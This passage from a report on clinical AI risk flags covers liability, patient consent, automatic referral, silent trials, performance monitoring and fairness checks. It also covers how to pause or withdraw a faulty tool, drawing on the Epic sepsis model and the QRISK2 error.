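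The more a system does without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for the harm it causes, according to the Taskforce's statement, as reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons. If the software refers patients automatically, the health system still has its own duty to them. The GP made no decision and so has little responsibility at first, but the hospital may still send the GP the colonoscopy report. The BMA holds whoever requests a test responsible for its follow-up. Software cannot take on that duty, so the health system has to name a person to do so before the first referral goes out.

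In all four cases, a patient is more likely to sue the organisation that treated them than the developer, according to NHS Resolution. NHS indemnity covers clinical care that uses AI, but doctors' organisations are still worried. eWeek's *UK Doctors Could Face Claims Over NHS AI Errors* reports that the Medical Protection Society, which supports doctors facing claims, has argued that doctors should not automatically be liable for a tool that someone else developed or installed. The society has an obvious interest, but the concern is widespread. According to Browne Jacobson's *AI in healthcare*, between 77% and 88% of respondents to the National Commission's call for evidence found the liability framework insufficient or full of significant gaps.

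The Commission wants contracts between manufacturers and health providers to set out each side's safety commitments, and the PHG Foundation similarly wants the risk to be shared. A contract for a flag should specify who tests the software after an update, how quickly the vendor must report a fault, and who pays to contact affected patients. A GP practice has little power to negotiate these terms, so the NHS bodies that buy its IT should negotiate them.

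### What patients can know and refuse

Health services in the UK and the EU do not usually ask for consent before software scores a patient's record. They generally rely on their legal role in providing care, so they must tell patients how their data is used but do not need permission. That information may be a paragraph in a privacy notice that few people read. Patients told the National Commission that they want to know when AI plays a part in their care, and it recommended a proportionate way to inform them. The GP or nurse could tell a flagged patient that a computer check of past blood tests prompted the call. Geisinger's nurses mentioned an "additional analysis", which is true but does not make clear that software picked out the patient.

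Patients in the UK and the EU have a right to a copy of their personal data, which should include a stored risk score. US patients have a similar right to records that clinicians use to make decisions about them. The US model cards describe the tool for clinicians and do not include individual patients' results.

Showing a patient a score without explanation can be worse than showing no score. A patient who finds "ColonFlag 99.8" in her online record could reasonably think she almost certainly has cancer, when the chance is closer to one in ten. If a practice puts scores in records that patients can read, it should also give the risk as a number out of 100 people and explain what happens next.

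The test itself requires consent. Since the UK Supreme Court's ruling in *Montgomery* (2015), doctors have had to tell patients about the material risks of a treatment and any reasonable alternatives. For the woman with anaemia, that would include her 5 in 100 chance of cancer, the small risk of bleeding or a torn bowel, and the option of a stool test first. She can refuse all of it, and the software should then stop prompting for a while unless she has a much worse blood result.

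Patients in the UK and the EU can object to the use of their data for risk scoring, but a health service can override the objection if it has compelling grounds. The software also needs a setting to exclude individual patients, and staff should explain that it will then no longer flag missed results for them. The choice matters most for dementia, because some people would rather not know they have it, and a diagnosis can affect their driving licence, insurance and relationships even when treatment can do little.

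### Referral without a clinician's sign-off

The main argument for automatic referral is that clinicians often do not act on flags. Clinicians at Wake Forest ignored most of the liver alerts, and even with the much more successful reminder in Hong Kong and Malaysia, two-thirds of flagged patients got no referral or test. Automatic referral would also treat people with the same score alike, whichever GP they have. There is a precedent in the English bowel screening programme, which already invites people by age without asking their GP.

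Screening programmes, however, have accurate invitation lists, while about a third of the patients on Atlas and colleagues' list should not have been on it. Without a clinician's check, a woman with terminal cancer might get a letter about a possible tumour. A clinician can also ask about heavy periods or a private colonoscopy and find out whether a patient is too frail for the laxatives, which software cannot do.

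The check also takes little staff time. If a clinician spent three minutes on each of threshold A's 32,100 flags in the region, the work would take about 1,600 hours, or roughly one full-time post for a year. If the region's list were as inaccurate as the one in Atlas and colleagues' trial, the check would remove more than 10,000 people from it.

Data protection law also makes automatic referral difficult. Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone if they significantly affect a person, and the rules are stricter for health data. The UK has relaxed its version but kept tight limits on the use of health data. It is debatable whether an invitation that a patient can decline counts as a significant decision. A decision not to refer a patient, or to put them at the back of a queue, is more likely to count.

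A clinician's signature alone may not stop a referral from counting as an automated decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if others rely on it heavily. A GP who approved 50 referrals in a minute would be relying on the flags in a similar way. Such quick approval would also do little to protect patients. The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestions, and a clinician who has found the last 20 flags correct may stop checking.

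The Health Foundation, a UK charity, found in workshops with 78 people in three towns and cities that participants saw human oversight as a critical condition for using AI in health care. The group was small, and the finding does not show that people would want a GP to approve a free stool test.

Whether a referral should be automatic depends on what the patient is being sent for. A laboratory can run a ferritin test on leftover blood without new sign-off, under a rule that doctors have agreed in advance. A stool kit does no physical harm, so it could go out automatically once a nurse or clerk has checked the record, with a letter explaining why it was sent and how to decline. A colonoscopy can cause physical harm, so it should wait until a clinician has read the record and spoken to the patient. If that step becomes the bottleneck, the service can hand it to a trained nurse, as Geisinger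 did, before it considers removing the step.

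## Local testing, monitoring and withdrawal of a flag

A nurse who reads a flagged patient's record can catch a mistake about that patient, but cannot see the patients the software missed or tell whether the flag is less accurate locally than where its developer tested it. The health system has to check for both problems itself, before the first alert appears and for as long as the flag is in use.

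### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US vendor of health record software, released a model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, and Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital. Its AUROC was 0.63. The model produced alerts in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%). About 12% of patients with an alert had sepsis. The model could have helped only the 183 patients with sepsis who got an alert and had not already received antibiotics in time.

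Most of the gap came from different definitions of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained this way partly learns to recognise patients whom doctors are already treating. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health agencies and ignored scores generated after a clinician had intervened. A cancer flag can have the same weakness if its inputs include tests that GPs order when they already suspect cancer.

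Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each health system can train on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits. It outperformed the first version at all four health systems, but the results varied widely.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Share of alerts that were right |
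|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. MetroHealth had the best AUROC, but its alerts were not the most reliable because sepsis was rarest there. The figures also leave out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count, because the model could not score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan.

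Epic told the researchers that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version in August 2025. More than 100 others were still using the old one, four years after the Michigan study.

### From a silent trial to a full rollout

A health system that wants to avoid Michigan's experience should first name a clinical owner for the flag. *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) reports interviews with 21 experts. Nearly all knew that models can get worse over time, but most institutions checked them only occasionally, and often nobody was clearly responsible for doing so. One interviewee had worked at an institution where a laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher noticed that the data made no sense. The owner of a referral flag could be a GP or specialist who has paid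 hours for the work, a deputy, and contacts in the laboratory, the IT department and the endoscopy unit.

The owner can then start a silent trial, in which the software runs on live records and stores its results where clinicians cannot see them. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London did this for six months with a model that predicts how long children with heart disease will stay in hospital, according to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*. The team compared the predictions for 1,052 admissions with the actual stays, month by month.

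Silent trials often give disappointing results. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* describes software that searches doctors' notes for side effects of cancer treatment. The software did worse in a three-month silent trial in 2025 than it had on older notes. The researchers attribute this to changes in how doctors wrote and in which patients they saw. The software agreed with human reviewers on the severity of side effects in 62% of notes.

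For a referral flag, a silent trial can show how often blood results are missing or late, and how many people the flag would send for tests. Suppose the developer expects threshold B from the earlier examples to flag about 2.5% of patients, but in the silent trial it flags 4%. A region that scores 300,000 people would get 12,000 flags a year instead of 7,440 and, at 60% uptake, need 7,200 colonoscopies instead of 4,464. The region should learn this before it sends the letters. The owner should count new flags separately from the first run's backlog.

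A silent trial gives less information about accuracy, because few flagged patients will have had a colonoscopy. The team can read the records of a few hundred flagged patients to remove obvious mistakes. It can also run the software on the records as they stood two years ago and count how many patients have since been diagnosed. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such trials from 2015 to 2025. Most reported technical measures such as AUROC, and far fewer checked the output against what clinicians found. No formal guidelines exist. Project CANAIRI, an international collaboration, is writing some and wants silent trials to become mandatory, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

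Reviewers in a silent trial will sometimes find a patient who plainly needs help, such as a 62-year-old woman whose haemoglobin of 10.8 g/dL nobody has followed up. They should tell the patient's GP, even though this means the trial will slightly affect care. The team should agree on this rule before the trial starts and record each case.

The next stage is a pilot in a few practices, which shows whether people open the alerts, understand them and can order the test. In the Indiana dementia trial, Boustani and colleagues monitored the system logs as the software went live and found that clinicians were hardly using it as intended. They repeated the training and changed the screen design in response to staff comments. A pilot cannot show whether a flag leads to more diagnoses, because it has too few patients and usually no comparison group.

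A health system can measure how a flag changes referrals by randomising the order in which practices get it. Suppose 40 practices want the flag. The health system divides them into four groups of ten by lottery and switches on one group every three months. The last group gets the flag after nine months and serves as a comparison until then. Comparing the same practices before and after would be weaker, because a new guideline or a winter backlog could change referrals at the same time.

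This design cannot detect displacement if all 40 practices send patients to the same endoscopy unit. Flagged patients from the first group would lengthen the queue for everyone, so waits would look equal in practices with and without the flag. To detect displacement, the lottery has to assign whole endoscopy units together with the practices that use them.

Before rollout, the health system should write down what results would lead it to expand the flag or stop using it. It is hard to set a fair standard after staff have spent a year on the project.

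### What to measure every month

In this example, the software scores 20,000 patients in a month and flags 200.

| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Flags per 1,000 patients | 1,000 × flags ÷ patients scored | 1,000 × 200 ÷ 20,000 = 10 |
| Share seen | Flags that a clinician or nurse opened ÷ flags | 150 ÷ 200 = 75% |
| Share tested | Flagged patients who had the confirmatory test ÷ flags | 80 ÷ 200 = 40% |
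| Confirmed disease per 100 flags | 100 × flagged patients with confirmed disease ÷ flags | 100 × 8 ÷ 200 = 4 |
| Time to test | Median days from flag to test | 45 days |
| Change in waits for unflagged patients | Their median wait this month − their median wait in the same month last year | 38 − 31 = 7 days longer |

The team should group patients by the month of the flag and give each group the same time, such as 90 days, to have the test. With a 90-day window, the figures for June are complete at the end of September. Dividing this month's tests by this month's flags would compare different groups of patients, and a sudden rise in flags would look like a fall in testing.

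If the number of confirmed cases per 100 flags falls from 4 to 2, either half as many flagged patients are having the test or the tests are finding disease half as often. If fewer patients are being tested, the owner should talk to the practices and the endoscopy unit. If the tests are finding disease less often, the score may have become less accurate.

The median time to test can be misleading because it leaves out people who are still waiting, even if the queue is growing. The report should also give the number of people waiting and the longest wait.

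Small counts also vary considerably by chance. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, a method from manufacturing that plots a measure over time with limits for normal variation. The limits are usually set three standard deviations either side of the expected value, so a service that expects 200 flags a month would have limits of about 158 and 242 (200 ± 3 × √200). For the eight confirmed cases expected a month, the limits are 0 and 16, so the yield could halve without any month falling outside them. Over six months, with 48 cases expected, the limits are about 27 and 69, so a fall to 24 would be below the lower limit.

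Six months is a long time to run a faulty flag. The same paper suggests tracking an earlier outcome as a warning. For a bowel cancer flag, this could be the share of flagged patients with a positive stool test or low ferritin, which the service would know within weeks.

### Missed cases

None of these measures includes the people with cancer whom the software did not flag, because doctors seldom test them. *Correcting for partial verification bias in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2025) describes the general problem, in which mainly patients with a positive result get the definitive test. In the earlier example of 10,000 patients, threshold B flags 50 of the 100 people with bowel cancer. Suppose the hospital tests everyone flagged, and doctors diagnose five of the other 50 cancers in the first year because of symptoms. The flag then appears to have caught 50 of 55 cancers (91%), although it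 caught 50 of 100.

Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, propose checking everyone above the threshold and a random sample of those below it:

sensitivity = a / (a + c × N/m)

Here a is the number of cancers among flagged patients, N the number of unflagged patients, m the random sample size and c the number of cancers in the sample. With 9,752 unflagged patients and a sample of 1,000, each cancer in the sample represents almost ten among all unflagged patients. If the sample contains five, the estimated sensitivity is 51%, close to the truth. By chance it could easily contain two or nine, which would give estimates of 72% or 36%, so a service would need to repeat the sampling over several years.

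Tang and colleagues designed the method for reviewers who read patients' records, and they assume the record shows the true diagnosis. An undiscovered tumour is not in the record, so checking a cancer flag requires testing patients. Colonoscopy for 1,000 people at low risk would be hard to justify, but the service could invite them to do a stool test and offer colonoscopy to those who test positive. The stool test will miss some cancers, which makes the flag look a little better than it is. Sampling is easier for liver disease because the scan is harmless. Scanning one randomly chosen person below the FIB-4 threshold each week would add 52 scans a year.

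The service can get more from a small budget by sampling more heavily where missed cases are most common, perhaps just below the threshold. In simulations, Tang and colleagues found that this improved the estimate when missed cases were concentrated at certain risk levels, but helped little when the score did not indicate where they were.

### How a flag changes its own data

Once a flag is running, records no longer show what would have happened without it. People above the threshold have tests, so their cancers enter the record. Many people below it have cancers that nobody has found, and the record counts them as healthy. Retraining the model on these records will therefore make it underestimate the risk for people below the old threshold. The random sample helps here too, because the developer can count each sampled person almost ten times to represent everyone below the threshold. The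 health system therefore has to store who was flagged, who was tested and who was in the sample.

A model can also look less accurate the more harm it helps to prevent. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that if a model predicts a heart attack and a drug prevents it, the prediction counts as a false alarm. In their simulations, when an unchanged model raised the share of patients treated by 16 percentage points, its apparent positive predictive value was wrong by about 65% and its sensitivity by about 40%. This matters less for a flag for existing bowel cancer, because a colonoscopy confirms the cancer. But removing polyps during colonoscopy can prevent later cancer, so a model that predicts cancer over several years would seem to raise false alarms.

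One solution is to withhold the flag from randomly chosen patients, but this becomes hard to defend once doctors rely on the flag. A randomised rollout withholds it temporarily from practices still waiting to receive it. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating statistically how many outcomes the treatment prevented. Their method recovered the true accuracy in simulations, but it needs a good estimate of how well the treatment works and data on everything that affects both the treatment and the outcome.

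A harmful model can also look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that reserves radiotherapy for dying patients with slow-growing tumours, because a model predicts that they will live longest. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose it die sooner, and the predictions look better than before. A score used to delay colonoscopies for low scorers could look accurate for a similar reason, since few of them would be diagnosed while they waited. The safeguard is to compare outcomes for all patients, including low scorers, between practices with and without the score.

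### Laboratory and coding changes

A UK example of a fault in record data concerns QRISK2, which GPs used to estimate the ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. In April 2016 the software company TPP found errors in the version built into its record system, SystmOne. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* reports that TPP had left out some diagnosis codes and mistranslated others from one coding system to another. According to an NHS letter published by Pulse, scores since 2009 may have been wrong. The QRISK2 formula was sound, and the score was right if a GP cleared the form and typed in the patient's details by hand.

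Doing this for 20 random patients a month and comparing the results might have revealed the fault years earlier. A referral flag needs the same check. The service should also keep a few invented patients with known scores and run them through the software after every update. If the 62-year-old woman's FIB-4 comes out at 1.66 instead of 2.33, somebody has swapped AST and ALT. Invented patients do not pass through the laboratory, so they would not reveal a renamed test like the one that silenced the autoimmune disease alert. To catch that kind of fault, the software should count missing inputs every day, and the laboratory should warn the owner before it changes a test's name, units or equipment.

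Some teams also track the population stability index, which compares the current spread of scores with the original spread:

PSI = Σ (now − before) × ln(now / before)

The PSI compares the share of patients in each band of scores now and before, and sums the differences over the bands, weighting each by the log of the ratio of the two shares. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives a PSI above 0.25 as an example trigger for review. Suppose that 70% of patients used to have a FIB-4 below 1.3, 25% were in the middle band and 5% were above 2.67, and that the shares are now 50%, 35% and 15%. The PSI is 0.21, which would not trigger a review, although the share of patients above the upper cut-off has tripled. For a referral service, the number of flags per 1,000 patients is the better warning.

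A change in patients, like a change in data, can alter the number of alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from Epic's first sepsis model as COVID-19 arrived. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%, and total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. The University of Michigan still switched the alerts off in April 2020, after nurses reported getting too many.

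### Checking that a flag is fair

A flag can be equally accurate in two groups and still help one far more than the other. In this invented example, the software detects half of the cancers in each group among people who have a blood count.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with undiagnosed bowel cancer | 50 | 50 |
| Have a recent blood count | 40 (80%) | 30 (60%) |
| Get a flag | 20 (50%) | 15 (50%) |
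| Have the colonoscopy | 15 (75%) | 6 (40%) |

The flag finds 30% of the cancers in group 1 and 12% in group 2. A fairness audit of the model alone would find no problem. The remedies for the other two gaps are to offer blood tests to people who rarely see a doctor, and to help flagged patients with transport, interpreters or time off work. Two groups worth checking are men between 40 and 60, who had too few blood counts in the UK ColonFlag data, and people with a disability, who in Australia were less likely to have a colonoscopy after a positive stool test.

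Accuracy can also differ between groups, and checking for this requires enough patients in each group. About 96% of the patients in DULCE, the heart-tracing trial, were White, according to Boateng and Duong. The care teams that received messages therefore had only about 320 patients who were not White. At the trial's average rates, the model would have flagged about 55 of them and doctors would have diagnosed advanced liver disease in two or three, too few to tell whether the flag works for patients who are not White.

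In the Indiana dementia trial, by contrast, 55% of patients were Black and 15.5% were Hispanic or Latino. If diagnosed at the average rate, the 1,336 Black patients in the clinics with both the algorithm and the questionnaire would have had about 200 new diagnoses, enough for a useful comparison with White patients. But the main result is a single odds ratio for all patients, which could hide a difference between groups.

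The outcome used for the comparison can also be unfair. Owens and colleagues cite a widely used US algorithm that chose patients for extra care by their predicted health costs. It selected fewer than half of the Black patients who should have qualified. Similarly, if doctors miss dementia more often in one group, more of the correct dementia flags in that group will look like false alarms. The random sample should therefore include enough people from each group, and the same staff should assess everyone in the same way.

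Some differences in accuracy between groups reflect how common the disease is in each group. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the new sepsis model's accuracy by age, sex, race and ethnicity, and found that it mostly followed each group's rate of sepsis, with no major gap beyond that. Comparing positive predictive value alone would make a flag look unfair to any group in which the disease is rare, so an audit should report sensitivity too.

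### Pausing or withdrawing a flag

*From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's health, recommends suspending a system when required inputs are unavailable or its performance falls outside limits set in advance. For a referral flag, the rules could look like this:

| Event | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A blood result stops arriving, or an invented patient gets the wrong score | Pause the same day | Owner, deputy or IT manager on duty |
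| A faulty flag contributes to serious harm | Pause the same day | Owner or deputy |
| Flags per 1,000 patients go outside the limits and nobody can explain why | Pause within a week | Owner or deputy |
| The share tested, or sensitivity, is more than 10 points lower in one group | Review within a month | Owner, with staff and patients from that group |
| Confirmed disease per 100 flags stays below the agreed minimum for six months | Raise the threshold or withdraw | The health system's clinical board |
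| The randomised rollout finds no worthwhile gain in diagnoses | Withdraw | The health system's clinical board |

One person should be able to pause the flag without asking the vendor, and any nurse or GP should be able to request a pause, as the nurses at Michigan did. Restarting it should take more people, including the owner, the laboratory and whoever fixed the fault. At threshold B, the region issues about 143 flags a week, about 29 of them for patients who have cancer. A week's pause delays those patients' tests by a week, which does little harm compared with a fault that could send hundreds of healthy people for colonoscopy. The software should keep running silently during the pause so that the team can test the repair on live data.

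When a flag has been faulty, the team has to recalculate every score produced since the fault began. Patients who were correctly flagged keep their place in the queue. Those who were wrongly flagged and have not yet had the test need a call from a clinician, who may still find a reason to do it. People who should have been flagged but were not are the most urgent, and only the recalculation will find them. The original score should stay in the record beside the corrected one, so that a later doctor can understand the referral. If the health system instead withdraws a flag because it brought too little benefit, patients already referred should still get their tests.

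Correcting a faulty tool and reviewing the affected patients can take a long time, as the QRISK2 error showed. TPP asked GPs to stop using the calculator, fixed it by June 2016 and gave practices lists of the affected patients. The MHRA (2016) considered the overall risk low and advised patients to keep taking their medicines. TPP expected GPs to do most reviews from the record and to see only the few patients whom the error had moved across a treatment threshold. Some affected patients had changed practice since their score was calculated, so NHS Digital had to trace them and write to their new GPs.

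Practices then had to find time for this work, and NHS England's *Enhanced service specification (TPP) QRISK2 patient assessment programme* (2017) offered them £6.50 for each affected patient, funded by TPP. For 270,000 people, that would total at most about £1.8 million. The scheme opened in February 2017, eight months after the lists went out, and gave practices until the end of October to start any treatment patients needed.
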